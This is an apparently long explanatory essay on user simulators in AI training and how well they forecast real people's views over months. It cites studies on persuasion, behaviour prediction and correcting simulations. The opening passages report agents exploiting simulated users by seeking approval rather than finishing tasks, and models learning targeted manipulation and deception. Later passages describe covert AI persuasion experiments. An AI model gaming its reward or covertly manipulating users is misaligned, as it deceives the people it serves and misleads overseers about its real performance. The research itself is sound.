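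Zhou and colleagues found that language models often rate customer-service agents more favourably than people do. This affects what an AI learns to prefer only if the generosity depends on what the AI does, since being equally generous to every answer wouldn't favour any of them. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of a simulated user who agrees with the AI's mistakes, which an AI can exploit by seeking the user's approval instead of completing the task. Suh and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models trained on simulated user feedback learned targeted manipulation and deception.

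*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes how agents can exploit a simulator during training. Agents trained with a simulator whose replies had little randomness quickly earned high rewards. When tested with a simulator based on a different model, the same agents improved at first and then got worse as training continued. This suggests that they were learning habits that worked only with the simulator they trained with. Making the simulated replies more varied reduced the problem, though the researchers describe this as only a first step.

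### A test with real people

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, against different simulators, keeping the rest of the training the same. Some simulators were language models instructed to play a user. Another, the learned simulator, was a language model trained further on users' real messages in WildChat. Other language models scored the conversations, and those scores served as the reward.

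Then 283 people wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better answer on each of at least five turns. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, which was not a detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the learned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

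Tests in simulation gave a very different impression of the role-playing method. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another learned simulator, unused in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

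The assistant trained with role-playing gained 20 points with its training partner and about 12 with the learned simulators, but nothing measurable with people. Part of that drop could come from the judges, since language models scored the simulated conversations and people judged the real ones. But both trained assistants had the same judges during training, so the judges alone can't explain why only one improved with people. Suh and colleagues also don't distinguish exploitation from a simpler explanation, that the assistant had too little practice with difficult users.

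Increasing the size of the role-playing language model from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters did not significantly improve the assistant trained with it. The same increase did help with learned simulators, and the assistant trained with the larger one won 56.8% of comparisons on a benchmark of real users' tasks. Making role-playing more realistic, with real opening messages and varied personas, also helped on that benchmark, but the resulting assistant still lost 58.5% of comparisons with the one trained with the learned simulator. The study with people included only the simplest form of role-playing.

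When the learned simulator played the user, the advantage of the assistant trained on it grew from turn to turn. With a role-playing simulator, the gap between the assistants stayed about the same, so a test with that simulator would have missed the growing difference. With real people, the better assistant's win rate also tended to rise over the conversation, but the estimates for individual turns were imprecise. The two assistants also shared a history, because each conversation continued from whichever answer the person preferred. Neither assistant therefore had to continue from all of its own earlier mistakes, as it would in a separate conversation.

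Phan and colleagues found a similar advantage for simulators that learn from people. Across eight environments, agents trained with their 9-billion-parameter simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user. The advantage held with all nine other user models in the test, but those were simulators too, so the result doesn't establish that the agents would do better with people.

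## How well can anyone predict where a real person ends up?

The woman's simulated rating on day 90 could miss her real one because the simulator is poor, or because nobody could have predicted where she would end up. To tell which, we need to know how much real people change after talking with an AI, and how much of that change anyone has predicted. There is decent evidence about single conversations, but very little about conversations that continue for months.

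### After one conversation

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain pick an everyday question to ask an AI, such as "Should I start investing?" Each person rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns, and rated the statement again. In most conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4o a hidden aim. Some aims were harmful, such as steering people towards risky investments, and others were meant to help them.

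Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, some up and some down. The median change was close to zero and the standard deviation was about 22 points, so some people's ratings changed a lot even though the group as a whole hardly shifted.

The researchers then gave four language models the statement, the person's first rating and the full conversation, and asked each model to predict the final rating. Predicting the rating is much easier than simulating the person, because every message in the transcript is real and the forecast covers only a few minutes.

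| Forecaster | Correlation with the real change | Average size of the miss (points) | Average lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| "Nobody will change" | none | 15.7 | not applicable |

The last row follows from the other figures, because a forecast that everyone will repeat their first rating has an average error equal to the average size of the change, 15.7 points. Llama and Gemini did slightly worse than that, DeepSeek did about as well, and GPT-4o did 1.4 points better. A model can have a respectable correlation and still do worse than a forecast of no change, because correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size or biased in one direction.

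On average, GPT-4o predicted final ratings that were too low, and Gemini and Llama predicted ratings that were too high. DeepSeek's bias was too small to distinguish from zero. A two-point bias hardly matters in one conversation, but over 90 daily conversations it would push the ratings past the end of the scale unless a good part of it disappeared between one day and the next.

Knowing more about the person didn't reliably help. When Shen and colleagues added each participant's age, job, values and personality scores, GPT-4o's correlation went from 0.460 to 0.453 and DeepSeek's from 0.384 to 0.424, with almost no change for the other two models. They also tried several existing tools for detecting manipulation in text. A conversation can be full of manipulative tactics without changing the person's view, and only one tool's scores correlated with how far people's views moved, at 0.14.

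Some of the models' success may have little to do with reading the conversation. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by at most 5 points but can fall by 95, so the first rating alone helps predict the change. But these four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so 0.46 is unlikely to be the limit.

### What a correlation of 0.4 is worth

A correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variance in one set that the best straight-line forecast from the other explains. If r is 0.4, the forecast explains 16% of the variance and leaves 84% unexplained.

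Variance is in squared points, so the gain in points is smaller than 16%. The typical error is multiplied by √(1 − r²), which is 0.92 when r = 0.4. If changes have a standard deviation of 22.4 points, a forecaster with that r reduces the typical error to 20.5 points.

Suppose the woman spends one evening arguing with the AI about the road charge, starting from 40. Without reading the conversation, we might say she will probably finish within 22 points of her starting rating. After reading it, we could shift the middle of that range a little and narrow it by two points on either side. The correlation is more useful for picking out which of two people moved more. If changes are normally distributed, a forecaster with r = 0.4 will rank the two correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

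The forecaster is also more useful for groups. If the errors for different people are independent, the average forecast for a thousand people like this woman is off by about 0.6 points plus any bias the model has, even though the forecast for her alone could be nearly useless.

### Three months of real behaviour

No published study has tracked a person's opinion turn by turn through months of conversation and tested forecasts against those data. The closest substitute is a record of what people did on a video app.

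*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniBehavior, a test built from the logs of 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese platform where people watch videos, shop, search and write to customer service. The logs cover three months and more than two million interactions. For each of 6,000 moments, a language model received the user's profile, history and current situation, then predicted what the user did, such as liking a video, buying a product or sending a particular kind of message. The model always received the user's real history, so the test measures one-step error and errors can't compound.

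The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 on a combined scale of 0 to 100, and GPT-5.2 scored 39.07. Three people with engineering degrees tried a sample of the same kinds of task, using a searchable version of the history, and averaged 56.11. The gap shows that the record held clues the models missed, so some of what looks like human unpredictability was the models' failure to use the available information.

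Qwen3 235B needed a user's own history to predict that user's choices clearly better than guessing. Chen, Xu and colleagues measured how often the model gave a higher score to an action the user took than to one the user didn't take, where guessing gives 0.5. The figure was 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with somebody else's. Demographic facts and the current situation therefore barely helped the model predict these choices, so a simulation based on a paragraph of description may also predict a person's choices poorly.

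Yet longer histories soon stopped helping. For 66 users with very long records, extending the input from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens didn't consistently improve the predictions. A separate analysis suggests that old behaviour is still informative, though. A language model traced 180 purchases and similar decisions back through the logs, and people checked its work. More than 60% of the decisions drew on something from over three days earlier. In one case, a search for a phone brand led to videos, a live broadcast and, 12 days after the search, a purchase. If the woman's view of road charges changes the same way, the remark that prompted the change might be two weeks back among the recipes.

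Real users' interests also varied more from day to day than those of invented characters. The researchers listed the categories of content each person engaged with each day, then calculated 1 minus the overlap between consecutive days, where overlap is the number of categories on both days' lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.63 for the Kuaishou users and 0.17 for the characters in LoCoMo, a dataset of synthetic long-term conversations. The comparison is imperfect because a recommendation system picks many of the videos, and nothing similar chooses what LoCoMo's characters talk about. Someone with stable tastes can also score high, for example by watching cooking videos on Monday, football on Tuesday and cooking again on Wednesday.

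The most worrying result for long simulations is that simulated users were less distinct from one another than real users were. Real users differed from one another much more than each differed from day to day, and their ratio of within-person to between-person distance was about 0.29, compared with 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated users. The simulated users had converged on an active, polite, easily pleased average, so a simulation of one particular user was not very different from a simulation of any other.

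### The right average for the wrong people

Errors about individuals can cancel out in a group's average, which makes a simulator look better than it is at forecasting any one person.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, found errors of this kind when they simulated people in a real office. They filmed the office for a working week with 11 cameras, labelled what people were doing (using a computer, talking, eating and so on), and simulated the five people who were there most. They described each person to the simulator in six ways, from a bare name to detailed statistics from that person's own days, and compared simulated and real behaviour on 13 measures. On all 13, the error looked smaller when they averaged the five people before comparing.

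For simple measures such as the share of time spent on each activity, this cancelling guarantees the direction of the difference but not its size. The study measured error with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that stays finite. Averaging first reduced this error by 0.020 for time spent and by 0.069 for which activity follows which. With statistics from each person's own record, the total individual error in time spent was only about 0.010, so a gap of 0.020 isn't trivial.

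Days simulated from those same statistics had 32 to 38 more changes of activity than real days, which had about 27. Every method also made a person's days too similar to one another, and the statistical methods were worst, with roughly a fifth to a quarter of the real variation. Cheng and colleagues took the statistics from the same week they tested on, so the main results show how well a simulator can reproduce days it already has data on. Forecasting next month's days would be harder. The sample of five people in one office is also very small, though the point about averages doesn't depend on it.

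### What weeks of contact with an AI did to people

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the woman's 90 days. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

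Eight weeks of covert argument shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

If people's ratings of the road charge have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, the covert effect would be just under 1 point and the open one 9 points. The simulation put the AI's effect on the woman at 17 points, about 20 times the covert effect and nearly twice the open one, even though the AI mostly discussed recipes with her. She could be unusual, but if the simulator gave an average of 17 points for a thousand people, we should suspect an error in the simulator much more than a real effect of that size.

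The rating may also miss changes in how sure a person is of their view. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports on conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's stated views. The conversations consistently lowered people's confidence in their beliefs, for up to 21 days, and showed no sign of raising it. The woman could stay at 40 for three months while becoming much less sure of her view, and a forecast of 40 would look accurate until someone gave her a good argument.

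A short trial can even show the opposite of the long-term effect. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news items were real, discussed them with an AI that argued for the correct answer, then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by 21% on average while the AI was helping, but accuracy on the new items judged alone was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. Even a perfect simulation of only the first session would have shown an improvement.

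The decline is less certain than it appears from the headline figure. Accuracy didn't change significantly on the items people judged before each session's AI discussion, so the loss appeared only in the tests straight after they used the AI. People might have become less skilled, or they might have become tired or careless once the AI was gone.

### Why a small average effect doesn't make people predictable

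The eight-week experiment might seem to make forecasting easier. If covert persuasion over that period barely changes a person's views, a forecaster could simply predict no change.

That confuses the average effect with the effect on each person. The covert chatbot might have moved everyone 0.85 points in the direction it argued. Or it might have moved half of them 10.85 points that way and pushed the other half 9.15 points the opposite way, perhaps because they found it annoying. Both possibilities give the same average. A randomised experiment can't directly show which happened, because it compares groups, and no participant lives through the eight weeks both with and without the covert arguments.

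The spread of the final ratings gives indirect evidence of how much the effects vary between people. Suppose the effects have a standard deviation of 10 points and have nothing to do with where each person would otherwise have ended up. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the ratings would grow from 25 points to √(25² + 10²), or 26.9. With about a thousand people per group, researchers would have a fair chance of detecting that increase. If the effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, the figure would be 25.5, and researchers probably wouldn't detect the difference. In this experiment, the chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed, so successful persuasion would pull people towards the middle and narrow the spread, which could hide a wide range of effects.

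Measurement noise also limits prediction. In the misinformation study, the unassisted test in each session had only four new items. If a participant has a 70% chance of getting each one right, their score has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points from chance alone, and the difference between two sessions has a standard deviation of 32 points. Averaging over 67 people can still reveal a decline, but one participant's drop from three right answers to two is almost no evidence that the participant got worse.

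Even if the AI had no effect on anybody, people's views would still change. The woman's rating could go from 40 to 48 because of bus fares, her brother or a cyclist's funeral on the news. If the AI's average effect is small, we learn something about the AI, but we remove only one cause of change when predicting her rating on day 90, and that cause may be minor.

### Life events

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to measure how much ordinary events change people's preferences. At each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they expected to do in the next two weeks, then picked six preferences it might affect and rated them. Two weeks later they rated those six again.

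For 470 events that had happened or were under way, the researchers counted how often between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points. Three points is half the length of the scale, equivalent to a jump from 40 to 90 on the road charge. This happened after 17.5% of events (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The share was 46% with a threshold of two points and 7% with a threshold of four.

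Participants saw these events coming and chose the preferences most likely to change. Unplanned events might change preferences more. But we can't tell from the figures how much of the change the events caused. People don't use a seven-point scale the same way every time, so some ratings will jump a long way even if nothing has changed. If each rating varied around a fixed preference with a standard deviation of 1 point, somewhat under a tenth of events would pass the three-point test by chance. At 1.25 points, about a quarter would. So a fairly ordinary amount of noise could account for the whole 17.5%. Comparing these events with ones that participants had cancelled would help to settle this, but the main estimate leaves out cancelled events. The participants were also mostly in their twenties and thirties, and 87% of them worked in data annotation or AI training.

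Telling the forecaster about an event doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The same project tested language models on simulated people whose preferences changed after events such as a promotion. The models had to choose, from five possible replies, the one that suited the person after the change. On 200 questions from a set with the easier ones removed, GPT-6 Astra got 28.5% right with the full history and 27.0% with only the relevant conversations. Adding a sentence that stated the new preference to the relevant conversations raised the score by 22 points. The model could use the new preference when it was stated, but often failed to infer it from the event.

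People did better on a related, simpler task. Annotators saw the old preference and what the person said about the event, and a majority of three picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. The people in this part of the work were synthetic, so the "intended" preference was the one assigned by the program that generated them. Real people don't always respond to a promotion as an outsider would expect.

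### People disagree with themselves

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. This limits how accurate any forecast can be, so some researchers compare a simulator's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own earlier answers.

The best-known example is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, by Park and colleagues (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts, and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey as each person would. The model matched the person's answer about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own first answers about 81% of the time. Dividing the model's figure by the participants' gives the paper's headline number, 85%.

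This correction is sensible because, without it, a simulator would lose marks for failing to predict answers that the person couldn't reproduce either. But 81% isn't a true ceiling on accuracy. If someone answers "agree" nine times out of ten, at random, two of their answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a forecaster who always says "agree" will be right 90% of the time. If the ceiling were 90%, a simulator with 69% accuracy would have achieved 77% of what was possible, and the headline number would overstate its performance.

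The same idea applies to the correlations in the single-conversation study. Suppose each rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 8 points. The change is the difference between two ratings, so this random variation adds 2 × 8², or 128, to its variance. The total variance of the change is 22.4², or 502, so about 75% of it is real change. A perfect forecast of the real change would then have a correlation of √0.75, or about 0.86, with the measured change. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.46 would correspond to 0.53 with the real change, so random variation would explain some of the shortfall, but not most of it.

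Retests two weeks apart also don't show whether a person's answer changed because the first was careless or because something happened in between that changed their view. Asking again an hour later would separate these causes better, but people would remember what they had said. The survey simulations describe what people think now and don't follow anyone through three months of conversation, so 85% isn't an estimate of how well the woman's rating on day 90 can be forecast.

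### A much larger record

Forecasts of individuals may fail because researchers know too little about each person. The Fragile Families Challenge tested this on a large scale, as Salganik and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). 160 teams had almost 13,000 variables on each of 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and age 9. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

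The best models accounted for about 20% of the variance in hardship and grades, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four predictors, three about the mother when the child was born and one about the family's situation when the child was 9, did almost as well.

Twenty per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, close to what GPT-4o achieved in predicting changes of belief over a few minutes. The similarity is a coincidence, because the tasks have almost nothing in common, and six years is far longer than 90 days. The challenge also predates today's language models, and survey variables omit much of what a chat log would contain, such as what a parent was worrying about on a particular day. The finding that extra detail helps little still carries over, as thousands of additional variables and much more sophisticated methods barely improved on four well-chosen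 facts.

This doesn't prove that the families' lives were unpredictable. The best forecast so far shows only the minimum that can be predicted, and a later one may do better. Evidence for an upper limit is hard to get, because any failed forecast could be the forecaster's fault.

### The simulator's share of the error

Suppose we run the simulator many times for each of a thousand people, take the average ending for each, and compare it with the person's real rating on day 90. The squared error has three parts, which add up if they are independent:

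average squared error = (simulator's error)² + (later events)² + (wobble in the rating)²

The simulator's error is the distance between its average ending and the average ending across all the ways the person's 90 days could have gone. Later events are what could have made those 90 days go differently. The wobble is the difference between two ratings the person might have given on the same afternoon. Each term stands for a typical size across people.

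Suppose the typical total error is 14 points, the wobble is 5 points, and later events contribute 8 points. These sizes are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones over months of conversation with an AI. Subtracting the squares leaves 196 − 25 − 64 = 107 for the simulator, or a typical error of 10.3 points. A perfect simulator would still typically miss by √(25 + 64), or 9.4 points.

Researchers could roughly estimate how much error comes from short-term variation in people's answers and how much comes from later events. They could measure the variation by asking people the same questions twice within a day or two. To estimate the effect of later events, they could have a forecaster make one prediction from what was available on day 0 and another with a list of what happened to the person afterwards. If the second were much more accurate, events would account for much of the first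 one's error. The comparison would miss events that nobody wrote down and, as GPT-6 Astra's results suggest, events whose consequences the forecaster failed to work out.

Whether a wrong prediction counts as the simulator's error or as chance also depends on what someone thought to ask. The brother's delivery firm existed on day 0. His influence seems accidental from the chat log alone, but one question about whether anyone in her family drives for a living would have made it predictable. The doubling of bus fares on day 31 may have been in the council's published plans. But if rain on the morning of day 90 made her miss a bus just before she gave her rating, no record or interview could have revealed that in advance.

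We can't separate these for the woman alone, because she lives through the 90 days once and gives one rating. If the average of all her possible endings is 50 and the typical spread is 9.4 points, even a perfect simulator could only give her an 80% chance of finishing between 38 and 62, a range that includes the 40 she started with. About one in ten of its runs would end at 62 or higher, so a single run that ended 14 points above her real rating would be weak evidence of a fault. Over many people, we could check whether about 80% of the real ratings fell inside the simulator's 80% ranges. Simulators that make people too uniform, like those tested on the Kuaishou users and the office workers, are likely to produce ranges that are too narrow.

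## Can a long simulation be corrected along the way?

Suppose the simulated woman's rating has reached 56 by day 45. Researchers could ask the real woman for her rating that day, replace the simulated conversation history with her real one, and continue from there. Restarting or correcting a simulation with fresh observations of the real person is called re-anchoring. Researchers can also train a simulator to recover from its own mistakes, stop it when it becomes unreliable, or have it keep a written record of the person's state.

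### Restarting from real observations

Several times a day, weather services compare their model's latest short forecast with new measurements from ground stations, balloons and satellites, adjust the model's estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and start the next forecast from that estimate. Engineers do something similar with digital twins, which *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as typically tied to one physical asset or process and kept in sync with it.

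In the earlier example with a bias of 0.05 points a turn and L = 1, the error reached 90 points by day 90. Restarting every 15 days from an exact rating would keep it below 15 points, and restarting every morning would keep it to 1 point.

Her ratings aren't exact, though, so replacing the simulated rating with the measured one can make things worse. It is better to average the two, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable:

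weight on her new rating = (forecast error)² / [(forecast error)² + (rating error)²]

If the simulation is typically off by 10 points and her ratings vary by 5, her new rating gets a weight of 0.8. When the simulation gives 56 and she says 46, the corrected value is 48, with a typical error of 4.5 points. If the simulation is typically off by only 1 point, her rating gets a weight of 0.04, so there is little reason to ask every day. The formula assumes that both errors average to zero, so a steady bias has to be corrected separately.

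Re-anchoring a 90-day simulation to real data on day 45 leaves only 45 days to forecast. It can't improve a forecast that someone needs on day 0, because the day-45 data doesn't exist yet.

### Short branches from recorded data

When the aim is to train an AI, researchers can restart from old records instead of waiting for new observations. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced a method called model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which repeats four steps:

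1. Train a world model on all the real data collected so far.
2. Act in the real environment with the current policy and store the results.
3. Pick stored states at random and, from each one, run the current policy in the model for k steps.
4. Use the simulated steps to improve the policy.

Janner and colleagues call the simulated runs branched rollouts. In a conversation, one branch might start from the woman's real history at turn 640, with a new AI answering her and the simulator writing her next k messages. Other branches would start at other turns, so together they could cover all 90 days even if none lasted more than a few turns.

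The choice of k involves a trade-off. Let ε_m be the model's one-step error on data from the old policy, and ε_π the largest difference between the old and new policies' choices, both in total variation distance. R is the largest possible reward per step, and γ, slightly below 1, is the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Writing "return" for the total discounted reward and collecting terms, the guarantee is

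true return ≥ branched return − 2R × [γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ)² + 2ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)]

As k grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks because longer branches contain more of the new policy's behaviour, while the last term grows because every simulated step adds model error. Each extra step adds (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ) to the last term and removes at most ε_π/(1 − γ) from the first. The increase is always larger than the decrease, so the best guarantee comes from setting k to 0 and not using the model at all.

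This happens because the bound is very pessimistic about how the model performs under a new policy. To measure that performance, Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data and tested it, without retraining, as the policy changed. The model's error rose as the policies diverged, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data. If ε′ is the error measured under the new policy, the bracket becomes

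γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε′/(1 − γ)

An extra step now improves the guarantee whenever γ^k ε_π is greater than ε′. If γ is 0.99 and ε_π is 0.1, the best k is 69 when ε′ is 0.05, 11 when ε′ is 0.09, and 0 when ε′ is 0.1 or more.

In experiments with simulated robots, Janner and colleagues used branches of at most 25 steps. On a task where a four-legged robot learns to run, their method did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. On a hopping task, gradually lengthening the branches from 1 step to 15 worked best, but one-step branches kept much of the benefit. Branches of 200 steps were accurate enough to learn from but gave worse results, and branches of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

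These agents also learned to estimate how much reward would follow a branch. A 15-turn branch starting from the woman's record on day 32 similarly needs a separate estimate of her rating on day 90. That estimate could come from a direct forecast, which brings its own errors.

### Practising on its own mistakes

Ordinary training data contain none of the simulator's mistakes, so the simulator gets no practice recovering from them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). A program first learns from an expert's recorded behaviour. It then acts on its own, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation the program reached. The program trains again with these answers added to its data, and the cycle repeats.

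Ross and colleagues show that, with enough rounds, DAgger can reduce the quadratic limit for plain copying to about uTε, where u is recoverability, the most that one mistake can add to the total error if the expert then takes over. When the expert can recover from mistakes within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. The number of rounds required for this guarantee grows roughly in proportion to uT. They tested the method on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

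For the simulated woman, the expert is the real woman, but reading conversations she never had could change her. To give her response at turn 900 of a simulation in which the AI has argued for the road charge for weeks, she would have to read those arguments. If she only skimmed them, her response might not match what she would have written if she had actually had the conversation.

In *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015) replaced the expert with the recorded data. Their method, Data as Demonstrator, runs the model from the start of each recording and pairs each simulated state with the real state at the next time step. Suppose the woman's real ratings on days 0 to 3 were 40, 41, 41 and 42, and the simulator, starting from 40, gives 43 on day 1 and 46 on day 2. The new training examples would teach it to go from 43 to 41 and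 from 46 to 42. Nobody has to label anything, but the method needs records of her state over time.

The effect on long rollouts can be large. In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues applied the method to a toy car on a track. For a linear model like theirs, the size of the largest eigenvalue plays the same role as L over the long run. The method lowered it from 1.0122 to 0.9986. Over 1,800 steps, an error that grew at the first rate would become about 3 billion times as large, while at the second it would shrink to 8% of its original size. On a track position that runs from 0 to 1, the prediction error fell only from 0.0125 to 0.0120 at 50 steps ahead, but from 0.54 to 0.03 at 300 steps.

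For a person, though, a lower L may be wrong. If the simulator mistakenly takes the woman to 60, the method trains it to bring her back towards her recorded ratings. But a woman who really reached 60 might stay there, in which case the simulator would underestimate how long the effects of persuasion last. Consistency training has a similar fault, because it can hold a simulated person too close to a fixed description. Venkatraman and colleagues also note that the invented examples can conflict with one another, in which case the method may fail to find a good model.

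The car's control inputs were also fixed in advance, whereas an AI responds to what the woman writes. If she accepts an argument in the simulation that she rejected in the real conversation, the AI will respond to her acceptance. Her next recorded message, which followed a rejection, may then make no sense as a reply.

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) applies a related idea to text. During training, a model normally predicts each word from the real words before it. Scheduled sampling, which needs only recorded text, randomly replaces some of those real words with the model's own predictions and replaces a larger share as training goes on.

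The method raised a standard score for image captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using the model's own words from the start lowered the score to 11.2, since an untrained model produces mostly nonsense. But replacing some real words with random ones also raised the score, to 29.2, so part of the improvement may come from training on corrupted input in general. The model is also still trained to predict the next word of the real text, even when that word no longer fits. If the woman wrote "I take the bus" and the model replaces "take" with "cycle", training still rewards it for continuing with "the".

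Researchers still train models on their own outputs to predict physical systems. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) cites one such method, Data as Demonstrator, as improving performance in practice.

### When many models disagree

Another option is to run several models and stop when their predictions differ too much. The long-rollout study by Ni and colleagues, first published in December 2025, used 100 models trained on the same data. Each rollout started from a real history, taken from any point in the records, and used one randomly chosen model throughout. At every step, the researchers measured the standard deviation of the 100 models' average predictions. They stopped the rollout when this exceeded its highest value on the real data. Otherwise, the rollout continued until the task ended or reached its maximum length.

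They also rescaled the values inside each network (layer normalisation), which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Its distance from the starting point can therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. In one running task, predictions without this limit began to diverge after about 10 steps. The woman's rating already has to stay between 0 and 100, so this kind of limit would add little.

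The stopping rule had a large effect on average scores. The table shows how they changed when the researchers stopped rollouts at lower levels of disagreement (higher scores are better).

| Stop when disagreement exceeds | 12 robot tasks from one benchmark | 9 robot tasks from another |
|---|---|---|
| The highest level in the real data | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| The 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| The 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 |
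| The 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |

With the most permissive rule, the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps in nearly all the tasks that allowed 1,000. The score on the first benchmark fell from 80.1 with 100 models to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with 5.

The best competing methods averaged 83.6 and 73.3 on the two benchmarks. Long rollouts set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of those improvements were statistically significant. On a set of maze tasks, the long-rollout method scored 28.8, while the best competing model-based method scored 64.9.

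These results may be compatible with the earlier finding that short branches work best. Janner and colleagues used the same rollout length wherever a branch started, while Ni and colleagues let each rollout continue as long as the models agreed. The agents in Ni and colleagues' study also learned only from a fixed set of records and had no penalty for straying from it, which left short rollouts prone to the overestimates mentioned earlier.

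The same benefit would be harder to get when simulating a person. The method did worst when the data covered a narrow range of behaviour, ranking among the best in only 3 of 15 such cases, compared with 10 of the other 18. One woman's conversations with one AI are likely to be similarly narrow. Ni and colleagues also followed common practice by choosing two of the settings for each dataset by how well the agent performed in the true environment. For the woman, that would be like tuning the simulator after seeing her rating on day 90.

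A more serious problem is that the simulators' forecasts can be close together and still be wrong. Suppose 100 simulators share a bias of 0.02 points a turn towards the charge, and their individual biases vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.002. If L is 1, their average forecast after 1,800 turns will be 36 points too high, but the standard deviation between forecasts will be only 3.6 points. Simulators built from the same language model could easily share a tendency to agree too readily, and the small spread between their forecasts would then give false confidence.

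If the rule stops the simulation on day 15, researchers still have no forecast for day 90. They could ask the woman for a new rating or switch to a direct forecast. Otherwise, they should report that the simulation is reliable for only 15 days.

### Keeping a record of the person's life

Some simulators keep an explicit record of the person's state, so they don't have to work it out from a long transcript every time. *E²Sim*, by Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026), keeps characteristics such as background, personality and habits fixed during a simulation, but lets goals, plans, interests and knowledge change. It also keeps a record of the shared world. An event changes what a simulated person knows only once that person could have found out about it.

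Six times a day, the program proposes goals for work and private life and picks which to pursue. It writes several versions of what might happen next, from good to bad, and chooses one at random. A language model then judges whether the chosen action could happen, and the program updates both records. The choice is random because the language model otherwise tended to choose successful outcomes. When the researchers removed the random choice, the share of actions that did not happen as planned fell from 49% to 19%, and exact repetition rose from 2% to 8%.

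Gong and colleagues used E²Sim to simulate ten people for 60 days and compared it with four simpler ways of prompting the same language model. With E²Sim, 22% of actions were near-duplicates of others, compared with 61% to 74% for the simpler methods. But one simpler method scored higher on whether people's changes followed from their earlier experience (56.5 out of 100, compared with 52.1 for E²Sim). Gong and colleagues ran each method only once, and the same language model generated the lives and judged them.

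Gong and colleagues state that they measured coherence within the simulated world and did not compare the simulated lives with real ones. One of their tests shows that a simulated life can score higher on consistency without being more realistic. When they stopped simulated people from forming new goals, the consistency score rose from 53.6 to 58.5, even though those people had no active project 30% of the time in the second week.

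*LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) uses a theory of practical reasoning based on beliefs, desires and intentions. It follows a person through recorded movements between places and chooses what they want from an assistant based on their profile, recent experiences and surroundings. Before each message, it checks the assistant's answer against the person's memories, infers an emotion and decides whether to continue the conversation.

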